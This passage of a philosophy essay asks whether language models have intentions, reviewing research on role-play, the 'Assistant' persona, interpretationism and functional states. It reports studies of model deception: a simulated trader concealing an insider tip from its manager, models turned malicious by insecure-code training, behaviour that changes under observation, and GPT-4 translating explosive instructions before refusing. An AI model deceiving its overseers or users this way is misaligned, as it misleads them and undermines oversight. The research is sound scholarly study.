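Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested how much this matters. The model hosted a game of Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and reveals its letters as the other player guesses them. After four turns, the researchers split each game into several copies. In one they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the software deleted their reasoning,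 and in 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning was less reliable in a game where the models played patients with a secret illness, with pass rates of 2% to 26% without it and 16% to 82% with it.

Baldelli and colleagues also proved that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot do what the game requires. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The two words require different replies, but the model's probabilities for its reply are the same whichever word it is supposed to have in mind, because the public conversation is the same in both cases.

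According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers do the same. A model can store a secret in that reasoning, but it may not write the secret there, and some products may still lack such a place. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number games against ChatGPT Voice. In every game it claimed to have chosen a number and contradicted itself. At the end it either named a number that most of its answers ruled out or said it had forgotten.

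These experiments strongly support the conclusion that when a chatbot without private notes says it has thought of an object, it has not settled on one. The comparison with fiction fits well, since a novelist can write that the detective knows who did it before choosing the culprit. But the experiments don't show that a model never settles anything. If a woman forgot everything at the end of each minute except what she had written in a notebook that others could read, she couldn't host a game of twenty questions, but she could write "book the evening flight" and act on it later. A model could use the sentence "I'll look for an evening flight" in the same way.

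### When a character sends an email

Shanahan and colleagues recognise that role-play can have real consequences. If a model can use email or a bank account, it can steal a user's money even if it is only playing a thief. They concede that the difference between a model acting for itself and playing a character who does so then starts to look "a little moot".

Iago's plans harm nobody in a theatre, because the actors know where the play stops. But if the assistant offers the traveller a seat and the model then outputs a command that booking software carries out, the airline really does reserve the seat and the traveller pays for it. If Andreas is right, the network's representation of what the assistant intends is part of what caused the booking.

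A defender of the role-play account could say that this representation is real but the intention is fictional. "The assistant intended to book the seat" would then help us predict the software without naming a cause of the booking. She could instead say that the representation does for the assistant what an intention does for a person, but then it is hard to see why the intention is only pretended. The comparison with an actor doesn't help her. An actor who plays a thief has his own aim, to perform, which explains why he gives the purse back afterwards, but according to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no aims.

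*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters, the view that characters are real and have minds, though perhaps not conscious ones. On this view, a character's mind emerges as the user and one or more models predict each other's behaviour. The assistant's intentions would then be real, but they would belong to a character that the traveller helps to sustain.

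If a character's aims explain what a model writes, changing those aims should change the text accordingly. Shkolnikov tested this with a story about Alpha, an automated trader that uses a secret tip and then has to report to its manager. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns should have shifted them towards concealment when it protected the gains, and towards honesty when concealment forfeited them. Instead, it shifted them towards concealment in both cases. With positively worded questions, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip rose by 12 percentage points in the first case and by 3 in the second. Perhaps the objective evoked the stock character of a crooked trader, who hides things whether or not doing so is profitable. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood what concealment would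 cost.

### The Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they acknowledged that further training might blur the line between simulator and character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that post-training refines one character, whom they call the Assistant. In their view, training a model on a response makes the Assistant more like someone who would give that response.

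They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also begin to express a wish to harm people. They reason that somebody who sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, so the training turns the Assistant into a malicious character. The effect goes away if the requests in the training data ask for insecure code, because supplying what a customer asked for is not a sign of malice.

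Other researchers have looked for the Assistant in models' activations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles. The activations for these roles differed most along a single direction, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. As a conversation gradually led one model to claim consciousness, its activations moved away from the teacher and librarian end. When the researchers held the activations near that end, the claims stopped.

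Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this kind and changed only the stored activations for the model's own earlier words. They then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a language model every time with it. The words of the conversation were the same in both cases, so the stored activations must have helped carry the character from one turn to the next. This was a small experiment on one model, but it is evidence that the character has a more definite basis than the role-play account suggested.

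The Assistant can also play other characters while keeping its own values. Beckmann and Butlin mention that the Assistant still refuses harmful requests when playing Voldemort, but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort character does not. The Assistant is thus fairly stable, though a long conversation or a little further training can replace it.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's aims belong to the Assistant. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. The opposite view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. This is evidence against the view that the network is a creature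 with constant aims.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They wrote a user message in which the user tosses a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one that it avoids, and stopped just before the result. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences were therefore influencing the user's words, whereas a faithful novelist would not let a character's wishes decide a coin toss. But because these preferences were the Assistant's own, the result is not evidence that the model has other preferences that are foreign to the Assistant.

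### Who meant to mislead the traveller?

Suppose a travel website's assistant tells a traveller that no evening seats are left, although the search results it was given list twelve. The traveller later complains, "It meant to mislead me."

He may be wrong because the false answer was chosen by chance during sampling, in which case nobody was deceiving anyone. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, about one in five sampled answers was false when the sampling settings allowed a false answer, and some false answers appeared even though the model had given the truth a higher probability.

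If the company told the assistant to hide evening flights, the company meant to mislead him. Shkolnikov compares a model in this position to a person reading out a misleading script. The case is less clear if the company only asked the assistant to sell afternoon seats. In the story about Alpha, supplying the deceptive tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with supplying only a goal and circumstances that rewarded concealment. Much of the deception in such tests may therefore come from whoever writes the instructions.

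If the traveller means the character, his complaint is that the text portrays a liar rather than someone who is misinformed. Shanahan and colleagues suggest checking this by regenerating the reply. The story will change if the character is making things up, but stay much the same if it is sincerely mistaken. A dishonest car dealer, by contrast, fits his lies to the customer, lying about whichever of the car's age and mileage the buyer doesn't know. Shkolnikov found some of this sensitivity to what the listener knows. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Alpha's manager did not already know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, although the effect nearly vanished when the questions were negatively worded.

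A character in a story, such as the smuggler who lies to a customs officer, can usually deceive only other characters. But the travel assistant addresses the traveller directly, and he plans his Sunday around what it tells him.

"It" might also be the network. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists the network among the things a model's "I" could refer to, along with all the instances currently running and the single instance serving one user. If the network intends to mislead people about flights, signs of that should appear in other travellers' conversations too. But David Chalmers, as Beckmann and Butlin report, objects that the network is an abstract object that never changes during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently across conversations to count as a single agent. A complaint about the network is easier to understand as a complaint about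 a tendency to mislead people.

If the traveller means the instance, his complaint concerns this conversation alone, and the best evidence may be in the instance's hidden reasoning. But a service can switch to a different network partway through a conversation, and the new network has to process the text from the beginning because it cannot use the old one's activations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the thread of a conversation, which can continue through the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other. Suppose the first network lied about the seats and the second, seeing only the visible messages, repeated the false claim. Chalmers's view implies that the traveller dealt with one speaker throughout, while Beckmann and Butlin's implies that he dealt with two,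 the first of which lied and the second of which may have been honestly mistaken.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind lasts only as long as one character does. On this view, if the Assistant promised to be honest and the conversation then drifted to a malicious character, the mind that made the promise would never have broken it. They acknowledge that this is awkward, since the new mind would begin with full access to the old one's stored states. Phineas Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but most of us would still say he was the same person and hold him to his earlier promises. Beckmann and Butlin also consider that a mind might consist of everything in a network that produces one character, wherever that character appears. The assistant that misled this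 traveller would then be the same one that was helping thousands of other people at the time.

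## The view that intentions are whatever best explains the behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and intentions that best explain its behaviour. On this view, it doesn't directly matter what kind of internal states the system has. Goldstein and Levinstein name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent defenders. Suppose the traveller's assistant searches for evening flights, finds one airline's website down, tries another airline and then asks whether he would accept a train. These steps are easiest to explain by saying that the assistant intends to get him home after his lunch. If nothing explains its behaviour better, an interpretationist concludes that it really has this intention.

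### What makes an attribution correct

A man walks to a bakery at six in the morning. He may want bread and believe the shop is open, or he may want to talk to the baker and believe the shop is still closed. Either pair explains the walk, so we have to see what else he does, such as whether he goes to the front door or the back. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other for this reason. On his definition, people who want something are inclined to do what would generally achieve it if their beliefs were true, and people who believe something are inclined to do what would generally get them what they want if that belief were true. An intention links several steps into one course of action. If the man finds the back door locked and taps on the window, we can say he intends to talk to the baker.

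An interpreter could explain the walk by any desire if she were free to attribute strange beliefs to the man. He might want to swim and believe that the bakery is a lake. Davidson's principle of charity limits this freedom by requiring interpreters to understand a speaker in a way that makes most of what he says true.

The best explanation also has to cover what the system would do in other circumstances, so an interpreter can be wrong even if her explanation fits everything she has seen. For example, the claim that a chatbot has chosen an object explains its answers in an ordinary game of twenty questions, but fails if the player regenerates the last reply and gets a different object. An interpretationist can then reject the explanation without looking inside the network.

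Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its materials and the laws of physics, the design stance on what somebody built it to do, and the intentional stance on the beliefs and desires a rational agent would have in its place. Saying that a hammer wants to drive in nails predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from knowing what hammers are for. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for the intentional stance, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold. But saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that it is at 18°C predicts no more than a one-line description of the switch. If the boiler fails, the thermostat won't look for another way to warm the room. Dennett regarded the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree.

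The design stance is less helpful with a language model, because its developers specify a training procedure rather than its replies. We might be able to predict that the assistant will suggest a train when both airlines fail if we know what it is trying to do, but not if we know only how it was trained.

### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from things they think anyone can observe. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. It also makes suggestions, tells jokes and accepts corrections. They then argue that one mental feature leads to others:

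1. Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
2. Anything that performs actions has intentions that set the goal of those actions.
3. Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.

Cappelen and Dever argue in a similar way from reliable answers to knowledge, and from knowledge to belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with plans that it can act on.

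Strictly speaking, Cappelen and Dever are not interpretationists, because they treat behaviour as evidence of a mind and not as what having a mind consists in. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they say, Searle's Chinese room and the octopus show at most that conversation can be misleading evidence of understanding.

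Many critics argue that models lack intentions because they lack something that intentions require. Cappelen and Dever often reverse such arguments, concluding that models have the required thing because they have intentions. Suppose we have a signed confession from Smith, and someone objects that the victim was shot and Smith has no gun. If the only reason to think he has no gun is that fewer than half of the people in the area own one, we should conclude that Smith has a gun. If instead a careful search found no gun, and our only evidence against Smith was that he owed the victim money, we should reconsider whether he is guilty. Cappelen and Dever likewise conclude that if answering questions requires understanding, then ChatGPT understands, because they are more certain that it answers questions than that it lacks understanding.

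Tiehen reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that models perform no speech acts because they can't form intentions about mental states. Both sides accept that speech acts require intentions. They disagree about whether it is more certain that ChatGPT performs the speech act of answering questions or that it lacks the understanding of causes that Tiehen thinks such intentions need.

Cappelen and Dever also reply to critics who say that a model cannot aim at truth because developers trained it only to produce likely text. They answer that millions of people wrote the training text intending to say something true, and that training passed this aim on to the model. To critics who point to a model's mistakes, they reply that children and adults also make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs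 Behavior*, report that Cappelen and Dever judge whether a system has desires by eight typical features, such as acting to get what one wants and taking pleasure in getting it. A system needs only enough of these features, so a model that feels no pleasure might still have desires.

The argument depends on the opening observation, which Cappelen and Dever defend by pointing out how good people are at detecting minds. We hardly ever think that a pavement has beliefs, or that a neighbour has none. If pressed, Cappelen and Dever would put our accuracy well above 99%. They discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that gave canned replies, as a possible counterexample. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange ridiculous after four of its sentences.

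But people built up this record when only people could converse fluently. Someone who judged by fluency alone would have done just as well then, but would now be wrong about any mindless machine that had learned to reproduce human text. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we recognise people and merely assume that they have minds. They reply that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This suggests that we don't rely on a human-like body, but those creatures usually talk, so we may still rely on language.

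We would also be less sure about Jones if we knew a film crew was working in the house. Pretraining gives us a similar reason for caution, because it would lead a model to produce "Paris" whether or not the model intended to tell anyone anything. Cappelen and Dever require a sceptic to go further and name a feature that models lack, then show that nothing without it could have a mind.

### Text as a field of action

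Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They accept that models represent the world, but ask whether beliefs, desires and intentions best explain how models act. They answer the worry that producing text is too limited for this by arguing that someone who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires, and that people already do much of what they do through text. Some models also control machines. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could direct a robot arm to pick out a bag of crisps from the objects on a counter.

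Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence in a study by Mei and colleagues, in which models played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The older of two versions of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. The newer version's offers did not change, but it asked for less as a responder if it had already proposed a split. They think this suggests that the models can use game theory. The changes could also be a simpler effect of the earlier rounds, which were part of the text the models were continuing.

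Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, test it and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan and then follow it. We can explain a long series of these steps by saying that the agent believes the code is in a certain state, wants to meet the user's request and intends to carry out its plan.

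Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for doubt. One is that users set an agent's goals, so the desires we attribute to it may only repeat their instructions. Butlin makes a similar point about desires, but both points matter less for intentions. Another reason is that each session starts afresh, so an agent cannot build up beliefs over the years as a person does. But an intention to fix a fault in a program has to last only until the agent has fixed it, and software can save notes for the next session.

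Their third reason is more serious for an interpretationist. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that post-training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than an ability to deliberate about what they ought to do. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, with no clear order of priority. If a patchwork of tendencies predicts the agent's behaviour better than a set of goals does, then by the interpretationist's standard the agent doesn't have those goals.

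A small change in the wording of a request can also change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants only to write a poem. Or one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the variation, and models sometimes say things they don't believe. The second reply is harder to test because almost anything a model writes could be an attempt to please someone. The aim therefore explains little unless we can use it to predict what the model will write. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open until researchers have measured how stable models' behaviour is.

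### A causal definition of intention

If we treat a system as an agent, we still have to distinguish what it intends from what merely results from its actions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, do this by asking whether the agent would act the same way if a given result were guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

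In general, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some alternative would have been at least as good for it, had that outcome been guaranteed under the alternative too:

value of the action ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

Suppose the traveller is anxious about missing his lunch, and the assistant can either reassure him or give him a bare timetable. The reassuring reply is worth 10 to the assistant. Calming him accounts for 8 of this, and the remaining 2 comes from being brief. The timetable is worth 3 and is neither calming nor brief. The reassuring reply also happens to contain the word "lunch", which is worth nothing. If these values simply add up, we get:

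- with calm guaranteed, the timetable is worth 3 + 8 = 11, which is more than 10, so the assistant intended to calm him
- with the word "lunch" guaranteed, the timetable is worth 3 + 0 = 3, so the assistant did not intend to use that word
- with brevity guaranteed, the timetable is worth 3 + 2 = 5, so the assistant did not intend to be brief, although brevity was worth something to it.

The answer depends on how much the alternative is worth. If the timetable were worth only 1, guaranteeing calm would raise it to 9, which is not enough, but guaranteeing both calm and brevity would raise it to 11, which is. When no single outcome is enough, the intended outcomes are, by definition, all those in the smallest set that would be enough together. The assistant would therefore have intended both to calm the traveller and to be brief.

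This treatment of combined reasons comes from a definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. Checking the deaths one at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither.

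Ward and colleagues changed the earlier definition because it could count outcomes as intended even when the agent has no influence over them. Suppose a video app benefits when people keep watching, and benefits most when someone falls asleep with it running. The earlier definition implies that the app intends people to keep watching only when they fall asleep, because that is the best result for the app. Ward and colleagues proved that, under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

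The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip this step if it already had them. If someone might switch it off before it finishes, it intends to prevent that too.

Bratman likewise held that intending an end requires finding means to it. But Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and they define the first. They say their definition captures commitment because it applies to an agent's whole policy, the rule that determines its decision in each situation. An agent's policy could still be to change course whenever something distracts it, so the definition doesn't require the resistance to reconsideration that Bratman described.

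### Testing language models

We usually don't know what different outcomes are worth to a language model, or whether they are worth anything. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their definition, which tests behaviour instead of comparing values. Under this version, a system intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the system does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its situation changes, and that switches policies only when it gains from switching.

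The test has been applied to GPT-4. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help. In another case, GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. By the same test, it had intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

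A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and naming C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

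The same problem affects the other cases, because adding a sentence to a prompt does more than guarantee an outcome. Strictly, the test also depends on whether the system's policy changes. GPT-4's weights stayed the same, so in one sense its policy did too, and only its output changed. Ward and colleagues counted any change in the meaning of the output as a change of policy, but admitted that it is unclear how far such terms apply to language models. The test also implies that a thermostat intends to keep a room warm, since it leaves the heating off if the room is certain to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The test can therefore help identify an agent's intentions, but we need other evidence that the system is an agent.

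Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, repeated the test on a larger scale with multiple-choice questions. For example, a user has a headache, and the model suggests a painkiller. The model is then told that the user has already taken one. It passes if it switches to another helpful suggestion, such as resting in a quiet room. Larger models passed more consistently than smaller ones, and models trained for conversation did better than base models. The best models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude Opus, scored nearly perfectly. Some base models did about as well as their post-trained versions once they had seen a few examples, which suggests that a prompt can sometimes produce the same pattern as post-training.

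The researchers also tested whether models would do something unethical as a means to a goal, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get a user the boss's job. The conversational model Llama-13b-chat scored lowest for this kind of intention. But it typically chose the unethical option even when the goal no longer required it, so its low score doesn't mean it behaved well.

### Usefulness and truth

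Sailors can navigate by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, even though there is no such sphere. A critic of interpretationism can argue that, similarly, a model may have no intentions even if attributing them to it helps us predict what it will write.

An interpretationist can reply that astronomers rejected the sphere because they found a better explanation, and that she too would stop attributing an intention if she found a better explanation. But a full calculation of a model's activations gives the exact probability of every token, which attributing intentions cannot do. If prediction were all that mattered, the calculation would always be the best explanation. Physics could in principle predict what people do too, though, and Dennett thought a purely physical description would miss patterns that really exist. The assistant might get the traveller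 home by plane, train or bus, using entirely different words each time. Its intention would explain what these conversations have in common, whereas separate calculations for each would not.

An attribution can also fail in new cases, as attributing the aim of making money to the trader Alpha seemed to in Shkolnikov's story. But if two explanations made the same predictions about every possible case, an interpretationist would see nothing left to disagree about.

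Critics find this view hard to accept because of cases like Ned Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would talk just as a person does, but only by looking up its replies. Cappelen and Dever can say that its behaviour is misleading evidence of intentions. An interpretationist can't, because on her view nothing beyond the behaviour could make it false that the machine has intentions. She could accept that it has them and add that nobody could build such a machine. Or she could require the behaviour to come about in the right way, but then what happens inside the system matters.

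### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede defend the study of behaviour on different grounds. They argue that researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions in a model's activations often can't tell similar states apart. For example, a climber might refuse to trust a rope with her life but use it to tie down a tent. She has the same beliefs about the rope in both cases, but for the climb she accepts, as a precaution, that it will break. Bratman distinguished this kind of acceptance from belief because acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that detected "the rope will break" in a model's activations would not show whether the model believed this or only accepted it. To find out, researchers would have to change the stakes and see what the model did.

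Intentions raise a similar problem. A system that keeps an alternative open may still be committed to its plan, since people often keep a Plan B while carrying out Plan A.

Friedman and Duede take their model from an argument in neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Weakly electric fish are a more detailed example. When two meet, each adjusts its electric field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

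Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training, standing instructions, prompt and available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. To study the sentence "I'll look for an evening flight," researchers could give the assistant a search tool and see whether it searches, tell it that the traveller has already booked, instruct it to favour afternoon seats, or remove the lunch from the conversation. If its behaviour continued to fit the intention in all these cases, that would be much better evidence than a single reply.

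An interpretationist could use this method, but Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether models have mental states. They want to know when people can trust a model and how to steer it. Goldstein and Levinstein expect more from internal evidence, because researchers have complete access to a model's activations but much less behavioural evidence than they have for people. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and that its descriptions of its own reasoning are often misleading. In such cases, looking inside the model might reveal things that researchers would miss if they studied only its behaviour.

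## The view that intentions are internal states that do a certain job

On the functional-role view, a system has an intention only if one of its internal states represents an outcome and brings it about in the way that intentions do. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which takes its replies from a stored table, could behave exactly like someone who intends to get a traveller home. On this view it would still lack that intention, because nothing in the table leads from the aim of getting the traveller home to a search for flights.

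The state can be made of anything that does the job. A bicycle brake can be a pair of rubber pads or a steel disc, as long as it slows the wheel when the rider pulls the lever. Similarly, an intention could be a pattern of activity in a brain or of activations in a network. Functionalism is the general theory that mental states are defined by what they do. Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists and that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism.

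Friedman and Duede set out the search for such states as a rule, although they doubt that it works without studies of behaviour. Let B, D and I be the lists of things that beliefs, desires and intentions typically do, and let R be a candidate state in a model. Then:

If R meets exactly one of the lists B, D and I, it is a belief, a desire or an intention, respectively.

R must also represent something. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which theories of representation have converged. A state must reliably carry information about a thing, which researchers can test with a probe. This information must also guide what the system does next, which they can test with an intervention. The first condition fits beliefs better than intentions. Plural nouns cause a state that represents plurals, but an evening flight that nobody has booked yet can't cause the intention to book it. Researchers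 therefore have to rely mainly on a state's effects to show that it is an intention.

### Williams's five marks

*Intention-like representations in language models?*, by Iwan Williams, surveys five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. Williams says in an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that the ideas about commitment and planning draw heavily on Bratman. If a travel assistant has an internal state representing a search for evening flights, for example, researchers could look for these properties in that state.

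The most basic mark is directive function, the job of making something happen. If the assistant searched when researchers strengthened the state and didn't search when they suppressed it, that would be evidence of directive function. If the state became active whenever somebody mentioned a search, but changing it had no effect on the assistant's actions, it would at most describe searches. Williams adds that a model processes a user's whole message before it produces its first token, so the same state might describe the request at that stage and direct the reply later. Under Friedman and Duede's rule, a state that met two lists of marks in this way would not count as an intention.

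Intentions also vary in how far ahead they reach, which Williams calls distality. Someone can intend to click her fingers now or to retire in her sixties. According to *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), without intentions nothing would connect a plan with later actions. In a model, researchers could measure the distance in tokens or task steps. If the state became active well before the search, and suppressing it at that point prevented the search, that would be good evidence of a longer reach. But if the assistant worked out what to do afresh from the conversation just before it searched, the conversation would have stored the decision and the earlier state would have had no effect.

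A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paid job leaves open which job, when and how. Williams calls this a range of abstraction. People need abstract intentions because they often have to choose a goal before they know the details. A state in the assistant would be fairly abstract if it led to a suitable search whichever airline was available and whatever language the traveller used. It would be less abstract if it worked for only one phrasing of the request. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a limit of this kind in function vectors, which are patterns of activations that cause a model to perform a task. Vectors from open-ended questions were nearly unrelated to vectors for the same concept from multiple-choice questions.

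Commitment involves both settling what to do and sticking to it. If the assistant's state for the evening flight suppressed the states for the train and the bus until something relevant changed, that would be evidence of commitment. It would count against commitment if all three states stayed active and each made its own outcome more likely. The interview distinguishes biasing an outcome from committing to it. Even a random draw of the word "flight" could settle what to do, if the states for the alternatives then stopped influencing the rest of the task.

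The remaining mark of an intention is its role in planning. An intention prompts a search for means and rules out incompatible plans, so it should affect other intentions as well as actions. If the assistant has a state for getting the traveller home after lunch, that state should help activate the one for searching evening flights and suppress any state for booking the two o'clock flight. Researchers could test this by changing "after lunch" to "before lunch" in the first state and checking whether the others change to match. If the traveller's message activated each state separately, changing the first would not affect the others, and the states would not form a plan.

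These marks are connected. Williams notes that abstract intentions need planning because someone has to fill in the details, and that planning requires some commitment. The richer marks also presuppose a directive function. A detailed, stable prediction of next month's weather isn't an intention, because its function isn't to bring that weather about.

The list could also include keeping track of whether one's attempts succeed, another function that Bratman gave to intentions and that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes. If an assistant has a state that represents finding a flight and does the job of an intention, an error message in response to its search command should lead it to try again.

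### Causing an outcome and guiding it

An intention can cause the intended outcome without the person acting intentionally, as with the man whose intention to signal made him so nervous that he shook. Something similar could happen in a network. Suppose researchers greatly amplify a state that represents reassuring the traveller, which disrupts the rest of the computation. The assistant writes a string of nonsense about cushions, and the traveller laughs and stops worrying. The state caused the outcome it represented, but the assistant did not reassure him intentionally.

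An obvious response is to require that the outcome come about in the way the system planned. The man didn't plan to become nervous, and the assistant didn't plan to reassure anyone by talking nonsense about cushions. *DPOCL*, a design for programs that plan what to say, uses plans in a related way to separate intended effects from side effects. In DPOCL, an effect is intended if it plays a causal role in the plan by contributing to the agent's ultimate goals. For example, a program might tell the traveller about a seven o'clock flight so that he knows he can keep his lunch appointment. He also learns that the airline flies on Sundays, but the program didn't intend this effect because nothing in the plan depends on it.

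A programmer can read off which effects matter to the plan in a program like this, but researchers have to discover this by experiment in a trained network. Plans also leave out many details. Nobody who raises an arm has planned which muscles to use, so requiring every step to match the plan would exclude ordinary intentional actions. A looser requirement would have to specify which departures from the plan are acceptable, and that raises the original question again.

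A more practical test is whether the state's effects adjust to circumstances. If one airline's website is down, a state that guides the search should lead the assistant to try another. If the traveller is still worried after the first reply, a state that guides the reassurance should lead to a different reply, and stop doing so once he is calm. Researchers could also edit the state so that it represents a morning flight. If the state guides the assistant's work, then the search terms, the advice about the airport and the explanation to the traveller should all change to match. If the assistant writes "morning" instead of "evening" but keeps searching for evening flights, the state influenced only that word.

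Simply amplifying a state, as researchers did with the Golden Gate Bridge state, is a much weaker test. Passing the stronger test would make a strange causal chain a much less likely explanation, but it would not solve the philosophical problem, because such a chain might still happen to adjust in the right ways.

### Representation without dependable action

A model can represent useful information without using it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied how models respond to what a user is trying to accomplish with a message. Six models from four families represented this communicative intent even when the user never stated it, but not all of them acted on it to the same degree. Where a model represented the intent without acting on it, researchers could influence its response through a direction in its activations closely tied to that representation.

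The intent belonged to the user, so this isn't evidence that the models had intentions of their own. But it shows why finding a representation isn't enough to establish an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein also treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate questions. Suppose the assistant always represents a search for evening flights when a traveller needs one, but carries it out only if he says "please". The traveller can't rely on the search happening, and later steps that need its results may not have them, so the representation doesn't do what makes intentions useful for coordination.

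People don't always act on their intentions. Bratman's cyclist may forget the bookstore. But if he rode past it every day with the shop in view, and had neither changed his mind nor met any obstacle, it would be hard to say what his supposed intention did. A functionalist should therefore ask what a state does under normal conditions, and needs some account of which conditions are normal for a model. Changing a few unimportant words in a request seems to keep conditions normal, but greatly amplifying an internal state does not.

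Stricter functionalists may say that a state can do an intention's job only in a system that perceives its surroundings, draws conclusions and acts. A model that only produces text has no direct way to find out whether a flight exists. An assistant with a search tool is better placed, because its search results affect what it does next. Whether this is enough depends on whether text from a website can do for the assistant what eyes and ears do for an animal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, propose judging an agent's goals from its behaviour and its internal representations together.

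### Communicative and artistic intentions

Functionalists can also argue that models have communicative intentions. Sceptics often assume that competent speakers have the elaborate thoughts about other people's thoughts that Grice's definition seems to require. If human speech doesn't depend on such thoughts, it would be unfair to demand them of a model. A functionalist can then compare how people and models produce language, and may find nothing in a model's architecture that stops one of its states from doing what a communicative intention does.

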